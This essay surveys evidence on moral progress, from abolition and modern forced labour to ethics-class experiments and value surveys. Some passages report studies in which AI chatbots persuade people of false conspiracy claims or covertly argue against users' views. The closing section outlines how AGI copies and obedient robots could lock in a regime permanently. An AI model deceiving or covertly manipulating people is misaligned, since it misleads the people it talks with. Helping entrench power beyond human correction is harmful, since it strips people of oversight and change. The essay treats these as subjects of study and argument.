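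Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher in the pragmatist tradition, connects resistance with reasoning. She argues that power biases moral thought because people who benefit from an arrangement easily find reasons to approve of it. More thinking by the same people may not correct this bias. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she says that people can improve their moral principles by testing them in "experiments in living", and that these tests are more likely to correct bias when everyone affected helps design and interpret them. She treats emancipation as a series of such experiments in Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and every other society that ended slavery.

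Whether emancipation had succeeded depended on what people thought it was testing. British abolitionists had predicted that free workers would produce as much sugar as slaves, while planters had predicted ruin. Brown thinks the planters were largely right, and Jamaica's output did fall sharply after 1838, partly because many former slaves left the estates to farm small plots of their own. The experiment was working for those who had left, even though it had failed by the planters' measure. In Haiti, Louverture sent former slaves back to the plantations under military discipline, and many of them resisted him as well. Anderson argues that freed people's resistance to the terms of free labour helped to shape everyone else's understanding of freedom.

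Anderson's account explains better than Singer's why slave owners so rarely reasoned their way to opposing slavery. It explains less about how abolition began, since Parliament voted to free the slaves before the British experiments with emancipation. Haiti had already tried emancipation, but planters cited it as a warning.

### What MacAskill claims

MacAskill argues that economic change did not make abolition inevitable and that changing moral attitudes were a large part of the cause. He then asks how easily those attitudes could have turned out differently. The historian David Eltis thinks the rise of liberal ideas in north-western Europe made abolition very likely, because people who believed in equal rights were under pressure to oppose slavery to be consistent. Brown thinks the British movement was a historical accident. MacAskill sees merit in both views and concludes that, on either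 one, the modern world "could be one with widespread, legally permitted slavery" if history had gone differently.

That "could" covers a wide range of probabilities. If Eltis is right, slavery would have had only a small chance of surviving to the present, whereas on Brown's view it might have had a large one. Elsewhere, in an interview that *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes, MacAskill says only that abolition "at least arguably, was significantly contingent".

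Brown also makes a more limited claim than the one MacAskill draws from his work. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can prove or disprove what would have happened without the movement. He sees no reason why slavery could not have lasted into the early twentieth century, which is still well short of today. He thinks the start of the movement in the 1780s was improbable, but that once slavery was regularly disputed in politics, some kind of legislation against it became far more likely. Wyman-McCarthy also notes that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill stresses that of the activists' choices. Anyone who wants to imitate the abolitionists can choose to campaign, but can't recreate the period just after the American Revolution.

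There is good evidence that the timing of abolition depended on luck. The slave trade bill of 1807 came from a government that took office after William Pitt's death and lasted about a year. In 1824 the abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton would reportedly have been satisfied to see slavery end within seventy years. The historian Michael Taylor suggests that emancipation might have stalled altogether if it hadn't come by 1838, since two of its leading campaigners, Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, had died by then.

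But even if the timing of abolition was lucky, abolition itself may have been almost certain. Suppose a lasting antislavery movement had one chance in ten of starting in each generation of 25 years. The chance that none would start in 250 years is about 35 per cent, so slavery could easily have survived until now. Over a thousand years, that chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the calculation holds only if the odds stay the same and nobody finds a way to make slavery permanent in the meantime. MacAskill himself says that abolition may have been contingent "on the scale of centuries or even millennia", which doesn't imply that slavery would have lasted for ever.

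### What would count as evidence?

The best evidence against contingency would be several societies that turned against slavery independently. There are few clear cases, partly because Britain used treaties, bribes and warships to spread abolition. Abolition under British pressure is weak evidence of what a country would have done alone, just as societies that copied liberal values add little support to Huemer's argument from convergence.

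French abolitionism was only partly independent of Britain's. Montesquieu criticised slavery in 1748, long before the London committee existed, and Condorcet attacked it too, so French thinkers reached the conclusion largely on their own. But Jacques-Pierre Brissot, who founded the main French abolitionist society, got the idea on a visit to London, where he met Clarkson. Saint-Domingue is a better candidate for an independent abolition, since Clarkson's committee didn't cause the revolt there. Abolition there still depended on the French Revolution, which had divided the colony's rulers and given the rebels an opportunity.

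In 1801, before Britain banned its slave trade, the Korean government freed about 66,000 state-owned slaves and burned the registers that listed them. Private slavery remained legal there until 1894. In China, several rulers tried to restrict or abolish slavery, but it came back under later dynasties. These cases suggest that governments can turn against slavery for their own reasons, but that without a lasting movement the change may be incomplete or temporary.

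Schliesser thinks MacAskill exaggerates how universal slavery was, citing early Stoics who arguably opposed it and many cultures that did not practice it. If so, rejecting slavery was less peculiar than it looks. But cultures that never had slaves don't show that a society can give up a profitable slave system, and slavery continued in Rome despite the Stoics' doubts.

Changes in related moral views would also help answer this question. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, suggests that if similar reforms arose independently, they probably had a common cause, while if abolition stood alone, it might have been a fluke. The women's rights movement can't settle this, because Brown says it grew directly out of antislavery. The abolition of torture is more useful evidence. Prussia had abolished torture in criminal trials by 1754, more than thirty years before the London campaign,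 so Europeans were already turning against some forms of cruelty. Brown thinks antislavery both drew on this change and added to it.

But people can live with moral contradictions for a very long time. Brown says he eats meat even though he considers his reasons indefensible. The United States abolished slavery "except as a punishment for crime", and until the 1970s Mississippi used that exception to run Parchman Farm, a prison where inmates picked cotton and guards whipped them. These examples weaken Eltis's argument that liberal principles would soon have forced people to give up slavery. Lay's example weakens it too, since according to *What We Owe the Past* he was hardly a free-market liberal and rejected the values of the market along with slavery.

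On balance, the evidence supports the view that chance could have shifted the date of abolition by decades, and probably by a century or two. It doesn't establish that slavery would be widespread today if the British campaign had failed, because the revolt in Saint-Domingue, the liberal critics in France and the wider turn against cruelty would still have been there.

### Slavery after abolition

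Every country has now abolished slavery, and no state has openly and permanently restored a legal right to own people. But states have since used forced labour on a huge scale. Nazi Germany had about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, and the Soviet camp system held about six million people at its peak. Both governments imposed slavery in practice without bringing back a market in people.

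The latest official estimates come from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the UN's labour and migration agencies (ILO and IOM) and the antislavery group Walk Free. The report estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, meaning work they had not freely agreed to and did under threat of a penalty. Another 22 million were living in forced marriages. Private employers and traffickers imposed 86 per cent of the forced labour. States imposed the rest, on 3.9 million people, more than half of them in prisons.

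The number of people in forced labour rose by 2.7 million between 2016 and 2021, and the rate rose from 3.4 to 3.5 per thousand people. The figures combine household surveys with other data, so such a small change in the rate may not mean much, but they show no decline. More than half of all forced labour is in upper-middle-income or high-income countries, so wealth alone does not end it.

Someone who thinks moral change is superficial could say that slavery has only been given a new name. The Adam Smith Institute's *Slavery is not history* comes close to this view, saying that slavery "changed its clothes and carried on". Legal bans can also be less complete than they look. Monash University's *Major new database reveals slavery is still not illegal* reports that although no country still recognises legal ownership of people, 94 had no criminal law for prosecuting someone who enslaved another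 person.

The scale of the change is strong evidence that it was not superficial. In 1860 about 126 of every thousand people in the United States were legally slaves. The official estimate for forced labour across the Americas in 2021 is 3.5 per thousand. The two figures measure different things, and hidden abuses are hard to count, but these problems are unlikely to explain a more than thirtyfold difference.

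The legal position of the victims has also changed. If a slave ran away in Georgia in 1850, the courts, the police and most of the neighbours would have sided with her owner, and her children would have been slaves from birth. An employer who holds workers captive today usually has to hide it. According to the ILO, Walk Free and IOM, withholding wages is now the most common means of coercion, affecting 36 per cent of people in forced labour. Physical violence and confinement still occur but are less common.

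Forced labour supports part of Spinoza's argument, that changing a society's rules leaves its people with much the same passions. Some people will still exploit others for profit or sex when they can get away with it, and governments will still do so to punish opponents or meet production targets. But the law affects how many of them can get away with it. Uzbekistan's government used to force huge numbers of its citizens to pick cotton each autumn, but has now ended that system.

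## What do experiments and surveys show about moral change?

Researchers can test an argument's effect by giving it to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing what the two groups believe and do. Such experiments are good at isolating causes, but most last minutes or weeks, and nobody can rerun the 1780s without the London committee to see whether slavery would have ended anyway. Surveys and death records cover decades or centuries, but they seldom show why anything changed.

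### Intuition and argument

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail" (2001) that people usually reach moral judgements by quick intuition and then look for arguments to support them. His best-known evidence comes from interviews with about thirty American students. They heard a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, secretly and with two kinds of contraception, and are glad they did. Most students condemned the pair, and many gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed this out, they often gave up the reason but still condemned the pair, a response Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

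Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) asked people whether they believed the story. Most doubted that the siblings would be unharmed, so they had a reason for their verdict after all. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) gave people the same story with either a strong or a weak argument for tolerating what the siblings did. Those who had to think for two minutes before answering were more lenient after the strong argument than after the weak one. Among those who answered at once, the quality of the argument made no clear difference. The case is artificial, and the experiment measured only what people said a few minutes later, but the result is hard to explain if reasoning only defends verdicts people have already reached.

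Haidt's theory gives reason a larger role than its reputation suggests. He thinks people rarely argue themselves out of an intuition, but that others can change it by getting them to see the case differently. This fits Mercier's view of group discussion and Singer's account of people who have to justify themselves to one another. Haidt's theory counts mainly against the hope that people will improve morally by thinking alone.

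### Do ethicists behave better?

If moral reflection improves conduct, we might expect people who reflect on morality for a living to behave better than others. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this on their own profession by comparing 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked the professors about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with their mothers, and checked some of the answers against direct evidence.

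The ethicists had stricter views on some questions but did not behave better. About 60 per cent of them thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not significantly different from the 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors emails that looked as if they came from students. According to BioEdge, ethicists answered 62 per cent of them and non-philosophers 58 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98 per cent of students' emails answered about 64 per cent of the test emails.

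*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) treats such findings as a challenge to the belief that intellectual reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. But a comparison between professions can't show how studying ethics affects behaviour, because people who find it hard to behave well may be drawn to ethics, and might have behaved worse without it. The comparison groups were also professors, who had spent years reasoning about other things.

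For some time Schwitzgebel and Rust had led all the published quantitative studies of this question, as they acknowledge in *The Behavior of Ethicists*. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) then surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and mostly got the same result. The exception was vegetarianism, where the ethicists had stricter views and reported eating less meat. Singer's arguments may have had some effect on them, although the evidence about their diets is self-reported.

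### A class on eating meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel worked with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer to test the effect of a single lesson. They assigned 1,332 students at a Californian university to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The meat group read a ten-page article by James Rachels, which argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering on factory farms, and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch a film made by vegetarian campaigners. The researchers looked at 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 28 to 25 per cent in the meat group and didn't change in the charity group.

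All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, so students might have bought less meat to please them. Or the film, rather than the argument, might have led them to buy less. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tried to separate these causes by using mostly teaching assistants who ate meat and showing the film in only about half of the discussions. The table shows the share of purchases that contained meat.

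| Students | All purchases, before | All purchases, after | $4.99 or more, before | $4.99 or more, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article, discussion and film | 30% | 21% | 51% | 37% |
| Article and discussion only | 30% | 25% | 50% | 47% |
| Not in the classes | 31% | 30% | 52% | 53% |

Students whose teaching assistants ate meat also bought less of it afterwards, so vegetarian teachers weren't necessary. The evidence for the argument without the film is weaker. The drop from 30 to 25 per cent was barely statistically significant, and the smaller drop among the more expensive purchases was not significant. Only 113 of the 730 students had usable receipts. The researchers also took the comparison group from students outside the classes instead of assigning it at random, so the 2020 experiment had the better control.

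Students' opinions changed more than their behaviour. The share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 per cent before the lesson to 54 per cent after it. But those who agreed still bought meat in 20 per cent of their purchases, compared with 26 per cent for those who didn't, and few if any became strict vegetarians. This fits Spinoza's view that desire for something at hand can overcome knowledge of what is good.

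The effect may last, at least for some arguments. Economists at Occidental College gave students a talk on how meat harms the climate and health. Records of more than 100,000 meals over three years showed that the share of meals with meat fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal, although early data had suggested that the effect faded within a year. Other attempts have failed. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised trials of a 20-minute film. Viewers said they intended to eat much less meat, but then ate as much as before.

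The wider literature gives no reason to think anyone has found a reliable method. According to *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a meta-analysis of the most rigorous trials found no well-validated persuasive message for getting people to eat fewer animal products. Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that two outside reviewers were mostly critical of that meta-analysis and wanted a more systematic approach. The Californian experiments show that a moral argument can change what people do, which many psychologists had doubted, but not that it usually will.

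They also can't show that students respond more to good arguments than to bad ones. Everyone who read about meat was assigned only the case against eating it. If half of them had read a clever defence of factory farming, those students might have bought more meat.

### Being persuaded and being right

Several recent experiments have used chatbots to study persuasion, because a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations under the same instructions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Champion debaters moved them 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved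 them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI.

People do change their minds in response to argument, and facts seem to be what persuades them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers asked an AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories in several ways. It did much worse when they forbade it to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments, but about as well as usual when they warned participants that it would try to persuade them. David Rand, a psychologist who has worked on similar experiments with voters, told AFP that the results of those experiments contradict the idea that partisans ignore inconvenient facts. He added that the facts the chatbots cited were not always true, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

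Hackenburg and colleagues found that the more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people changed their views, and that inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI systems made about 37 such claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a human pace and length, the AI systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had been practising against them. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much participants felt it had lied was 0.05, close to zero.

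In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Belief fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. Both groups revised their beliefs in response to what looked like evidence, but the group that heard arguments in favour moved away from the truth.

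Truth did have some advantages. Sixteen per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. People who had come to believe a theory also gave it up when a second conversation corrected the false claims, and ended up more sceptical than they had been at the start. In a later experiment, telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its power to spread conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but hardly changed its power to refute them. This supports optimists who trust in institutions, since courts that punish perjury and journals that retract false results constrain speakers in a similar way. It gives little support to the view that truth will win because listeners can recognise it.

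When someone changes their mind about a conspiracy theory, a fact-checker can tell whether the new belief is more accurate. The two sides of a debate about euthanasia or animal rights have no such check that both accept, so a change of opinion shows only that somebody was persuasive. An optimist about moral progress needs some further reason to think that argument helps the better view more than the worse one.

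Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In another of their experiments, an AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, but several months later neither had a detectable effect on what people gave.

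Repeated arguments over several weeks do not necessarily change opinion much. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Open argument seems to work better than quiet influence, although the subject may not have come up often in ordinary use. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in experiments have not appeared in real politics. Eight weeks is, however, very short compared with childhood, when most people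 pick up their values.

### Counting violent deaths

The trends Huemer cites are mostly changes in laws and attitudes. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker tried to measure conduct by counting violent deaths. He shows that yearly murder rates in western Europe fell from several dozen per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to around one today. He also reports that war killed almost 300 of every 100,000 people a year at the height of the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War and fewer than one in the early twenty-first century. He attributes these declines to stronger states, trade, the growing influence of women, and an "escalator of reason", an idea he takes from Singer.

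Critics have objected that Pinker's figures for prehistoric violence come from a small number of burial sites, which may not be typical. The statistical objection to his figures for war is more serious. A few enormous wars cause most war deaths, so a long quiet period may mean only that the next enormous war hasn't started yet. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) examined two thousand years of armed conflict and estimated that the very largest wars come more than a century apart on average, so seventy years without one would not be unusual. Aaron Clauset (2018) studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could confidently distinguish it from chance.

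Other statisticians disagree. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) used a different method on much the same wars and found that they had become less deadly, with 1950 as the most likely turning point. Pinker replies that he never ruled out another world war, and that he was describing the past rather than predicting the future. The recent record is less encouraging than the one he had in 2011. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any earlier year in its data, which start in 1946.

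The objection about rare, enormous events doesn't apply to murder. Most murders are separate crimes with one victim, so chance evens out over a whole country, and a five-century fall in the murder rate can't be luck. If Buchanan and Powell are right that states caused the fall by keeping the peace, the best-established improvement in human conduct came more from institutions than from moral reasoning.

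### Are values converging?

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, using surveys of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures. If people everywhere were reasoning their way towards the same moral truths, their values should have grown more alike. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, but neighbouring countries became more alike.

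Wealth explains some of the pattern, since countries with similar incomes per person held similar values throughout the period. But although Hong Kong and Canada grew richer at about the same rate between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Canadians also came to think it less important to teach children to work hard, while people in Hong Kong came to think it more important.

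This counts against expecting convergence soon, but countries can diverge even when they are all moving in the same direction. If one country's acceptance of homosexuality rises from 30 to 80 per cent and another's from 10 to 30, the gap between them grows from 20 points to 50 although both have become more tolerant. The slower country might catch up later. In smaller matters there is something like a shared direction. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules of everyday behaviour and found that these rules had generally loosened. Whether that is an improvement depends on the rule, and surveys can't settle the question because they measure only what people accept.

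The survey results also count against the idea that values wander at random, because then rich countries would have no particular reason to have similar values. Hanson could reply that wealth now pushes all rich cultures in the same direction, and that nobody has checked where it is pushing them.

### Why people think morals are declining

Most people don't believe in moral progress. In "The Illusion of Moral Decline" (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected 177 survey questions that pollsters had put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said morality had declined. Surveys in dozens of other countries had similar results.

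Mastroianni and Gilbert then checked whether people's reports of their own time showed this decline. They found 107 questions that pollsters had asked more than once between 1965 and 2020, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. Pollsters had put these questions to about 4.5 million people in all. The answers hardly changed over the years, even though people in each decade said that others had become less kind.

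Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the perception of moral decline by combining two well-known biases. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and the news reports plenty of it, so the present looks bad. The feelings attached to bad memories also fade faster than those attached to good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If this is right, people should see less decline among those they know personally and in the years before they were born, which they can't remember. Mastroianni and Gilbert found both.

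This is good evidence that a feeling of decline is a very poor guide to whether people are behaving worse, and it supports Sauer's impatience with the ancient Assyrians. But it isn't evidence of progress, since a flat trend counts as much against the expectation that people would become kinder as against the belief that they were getting worse. The trend could hide a real change if standards rose along with behaviour, so that people now count as disrespect what their grandparents would have ignored. Kant suggested the same about the complaints of his own time. Reports of everyday courtesy also leave out the treatment of anyone the pollsters didn't ask, such as prisoners and animals.

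### Losing ground on democracy

In 1900, New Zealand was the only self-governing country where women could vote in national elections. Most countries now give all adults the vote, at least in law, but in many of them the vote now matters less than it did. The V-Dem Institute asks several thousand experts to score countries on matters such as the fairness of elections and freedom of speech. In its 2025 report, the institute counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. Forty-five countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic.

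According to the same report, 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocratic rule, the highest share since 1978. India accounts for about 18 percentage points of this, because V-Dem now classes it as an autocracy that holds elections. Counting India as a damaged democracy instead would lower the share to about 54 per cent.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng have questioned whether the decline is as general as such scores imply. They looked at measures that don't depend on expert opinion, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggest that the experts may have become gloomier, which would be a version of the illusion Mastroianni and Gilbert describe. But a government can weaken the courts and the press for years before this affects election results, so these measures may show the damage late. Given what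 has happened in Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela, there has probably been some damage.

### Which predictions hold up?

The evidence best fits the views of the more modest optimists. Buchanan and Powell, Kitcher and Sauer all think moral improvement is possible but uneven and dependent on conditions, and the fall in murder alongside recent losses in democracy looks much like that. The evidence is less consistent with the view that argument alone brings people together. Argument can persuade people of falsehoods about as easily as truths unless somebody holds the speakers to the truth, and countries' values have grown further apart over forty years of cheap travel and instant communication.

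Gray is right that societies can lose political gains quickly. His claim that ethical gains don't accumulate is harder to reconcile with a fall in murder that outlasted the Wars of Religion, Napoleon and two world wars. War statistics lend support to Persson and Savulescu, because a single event could outweigh a century of improvement. Spinoza's low opinion of what knowledge can do by itself is also fairly consistent with the studies of professors and students, although the students did buy slightly fewer hamburgers.

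We can infer little from any of this about the next few thousand years. Suppose world wars break out at random, once every 200 years on average. The chance of 80 years without one would be about 67 per cent. If they break out once every 2,000 years on average, it would be about 96 per cent. The 80 years without a world war since 1945 are unsurprising at either rate, so they hardly help us decide between the two. Yet the chance of a millennium without a world war is below 1 per cent at the higher rate and about 61 per cent at the lower one.

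Even that calculation assumes that the odds stay the same, and over a thousand years they almost certainly won't. The long fall in murder took place under particular kinds of state, and the surveys of values cover only 41 years. If a change in norms takes three generations to do its harm, as Hanson fears, surveys can't yet show the harm from recent changes.

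## How could one set of values be made to last?

No survey of values has run for longer than a lifetime, so evidence about how long values can last has to come from history. MacAskill's main example is Confucianism, which guided Chinese government for about two thousand years. He sees in it a common pattern, "early plasticity, later rigidity". While several views compete, fairly small events can decide which one wins, but the winner is then much harder to replace.

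### From a hundred schools to one

Between about the sixth and third centuries BC, states fought over China and rival thinkers offered their rulers advice. Later writers called this the age of the Hundred Schools of Thought, though MacAskill notes in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* that there were far fewer than a hundred, and that only the Confucians and the Mohists had anything like organised schools. A Happier World's video about this part of the book describes three of the rivals. Confucians taught self-improvement, respect for parents and obedience to rulers. Mohists thought people should care about others as much as themselves and do whatever benefits the most people. Legalists thought people were selfish, and favoured harsh punishments, a powerful army and a strong state.

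The state of Qin, whose rulers followed Legalist ideas, completed its conquest of China in 221 BC, then burned books and executed scholars. Its dynasty fell after 15 years. The early emperors of the next dynasty, the Han, mixed Daoist beliefs with Legalist policies and Confucian ritual. According to an ancient history, a Confucian named Yuan Gu had to fight a boar in a pigpen because he told the empress dowager that a Daoist classic was the talk of a servant.

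Confucianism may have become dominant only after the reign of Emperor Wu (141 to 87 BC), who is usually said to have made it the official doctrine. MacAskill follows the historian Liang Cai, who found only six Confucian officials in Wu's half-century on the throne, but twelve in leading positions under Emperor Xuan, who ruled later and for half as long. Cai thinks these later Confucians rewrote history to give their school a longer record of success. If so, Confucianism was only one influence among several for more than a century after the Qin fell, and different emperors might have favoured something else.

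Examinations later helped Confucianism last. By the Song dynasty (960–1279), an examination based largely on the Confucian classics had become the main route to high office, so ambitious families had good reason to teach their sons the classics, whatever they thought of Confucius. The Mongols and the Manchus each conquered China and eventually recruited officials this way too. The government abolished the examinations in 1905, and the last dynasty fell in 1912. The Communists suppressed Confucianism after 1949, but it is now reviving.

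Confucianism clearly outlasted the people who first adopted it, but it also changed. Song scholars rebuilt its philosophy partly with ideas from Buddhism, and many people kept Buddhist and Daoist practices in private. It is hard to say how much of it survives. In the World Values Survey, countries with a Confucian heritage resemble one another, scoring high on secular values and about average on self-expression. MacAskill calls this suggestive but not conclusive. He also cut some striking claims about slavery's very long-term effects from What We Owe The Future, because a review he had commissioned left him unsure of the research behind them.

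Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, accepts that history has periods of change and stagnation, but complains that MacAskill never explains what causes them. Thomas Malthus, for example, thought societies grow and stagnate as their populations press on their resources, while Vilfredo Pareto thought cunning elites and violent ones take turns in power. Hyde is right that we can't predict the next period of stagnation without knowing the cause. The Chinese case suggests one. Schliesser points out that the Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, when there was no empire to impose one doctrine on everybody.

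### How unlikely must change become?

Two thousand years is short by longtermist standards. Sceptics argue that later events will eventually overwhelm the effects of anything we do now. MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, responds to this objection, and simple arithmetic shows how strong the objection is.

Suppose a value system has the same small chance, p, of fundamental change every year. Its chance of lasting t years is then (1 − p)^t. If p is 0.1 per cent, half of such systems have changed after about 693 years, and only about 1 in 22,000 lasts 10,000 years. For a system to have an even chance of lasting a million years, p has to be about 0.00007 per cent, roughly 1,400 times lower.

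| Yearly chance of fundamental change | Years until half are gone | Share lasting 10,000 years | Share lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 1 in 22,000 | practically none |
| 0.01% | 6,900 | 37% | practically none |
| 0.001% | 69,000 | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.00007% | 1 million | 99% | 50% |

Confucianism's long survival is consistent with the highest of these rates. At 0.1 per cent a year, a doctrine would have about a one in seven chance of lasting from Emperor Xuan's time to 1912. Anyone who expects values to last a million years therefore has to explain how the rate could fall to a thousandth of that or less.

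Even a small chance of lock-in would be enough to worry a longtermist. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody cuts the yearly risk of the values being lost to 0.00007 per cent, and that otherwise it stays at 0.1 per cent. The values then have about a 2.5 per cent chance of lasting a million years, almost all of which comes from the case where the risk is cut.

### What advanced AI could change

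MacAskill thinks the rate could fall this far because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Holden Karnofsky had earlier suggested that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In "Weak point in 'most important century': lock-in", he admitted that his account was "pretty hand-wavy" and was backed only by some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, not by an in-depth technical report. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman then worked out the argument at length in "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), and MacAskill's 2025 essay builds on it.

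**Errors in transmission.** Values change partly because people copy them badly. Pupils misunderstand their teachers, and children never take on exactly what their parents believed. A computer can copy a file exactly and catch damage by comparing several copies. Suppose each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of damage in a year, and a machine restores every copy to match the majority once a year. With three copies, the chance that the majority are wrong in any year is about 3 in a million. With five, it is about 1 in 100 million, or roughly 1 per cent over a million years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war or a saboteur could damage all of them at once.

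A perfectly preserved text can still come to mean something new when judges or clergy reinterpret it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore want to preserve the interpreter as well. As MacAskill retells their proposal for Forethought, a power that already dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution permanently could do the following:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
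2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it, for example by building all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack or accident destroys it.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AGIs now in charge haven't changed their goals as they learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. The two might not agree, since they disagreed in 1791, less than four years after both had signed it. Madison argued that it didn't allow Congress to set up a national bank, and Hamilton persuaded President Washington that it did. Copies of a single AGI would presumably disagree less, but they would still have to apply old principles to things their designers had never imagined. The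 proposal could still work, because lock-in requires only that the values with any real chance of prevailing fall within a narrow range. An AGI that decided hard cases unpredictably but never allowed an election would still lock in dictatorship.

**Death and succession.** Within months of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners, and within three years they had denounced his crimes. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind to a computer, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect by keeping the ruler himself alive.

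Living rulers also change their minds, but MacAskill thinks people may one day be able to prevent that by editing their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could choose to be so certain of his faith that no evidence would shake it. Others might edit themselves under social pressure, to prove that they would always abhor what their community abhors.

Parents and companies could also shape their successors' values. Most new minds will probably be AIs, whose preferences their makers can choose. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, progress could stop once people can design the next generation. This could happen without a dictator if enough well-meaning people want their successors to share their values.

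**Rebellion.** In Sharp's reading of Spinoza, violent governments fall because their subjects stop supporting them. This assumes that rulers need their subjects' support, as they always have until now. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because soldiers refused to storm the parliament building. Robots built to obey would carry out such an order. MacAskill adds that a ruler who could design the population wouldn't need to spy on it, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime.

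**Rival societies.** A single world power would have no competitors. Two or more powers could instead sign a treaty that AGIs enforce, provided each could inspect the others' systems and confirm their loyalty to the treaty. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that every power keeps whatever it has. In the past, castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. MacAskill thinks the distances between stars might give them a permanent one, in which case the first group to settle a star system could hold it indefinitely. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

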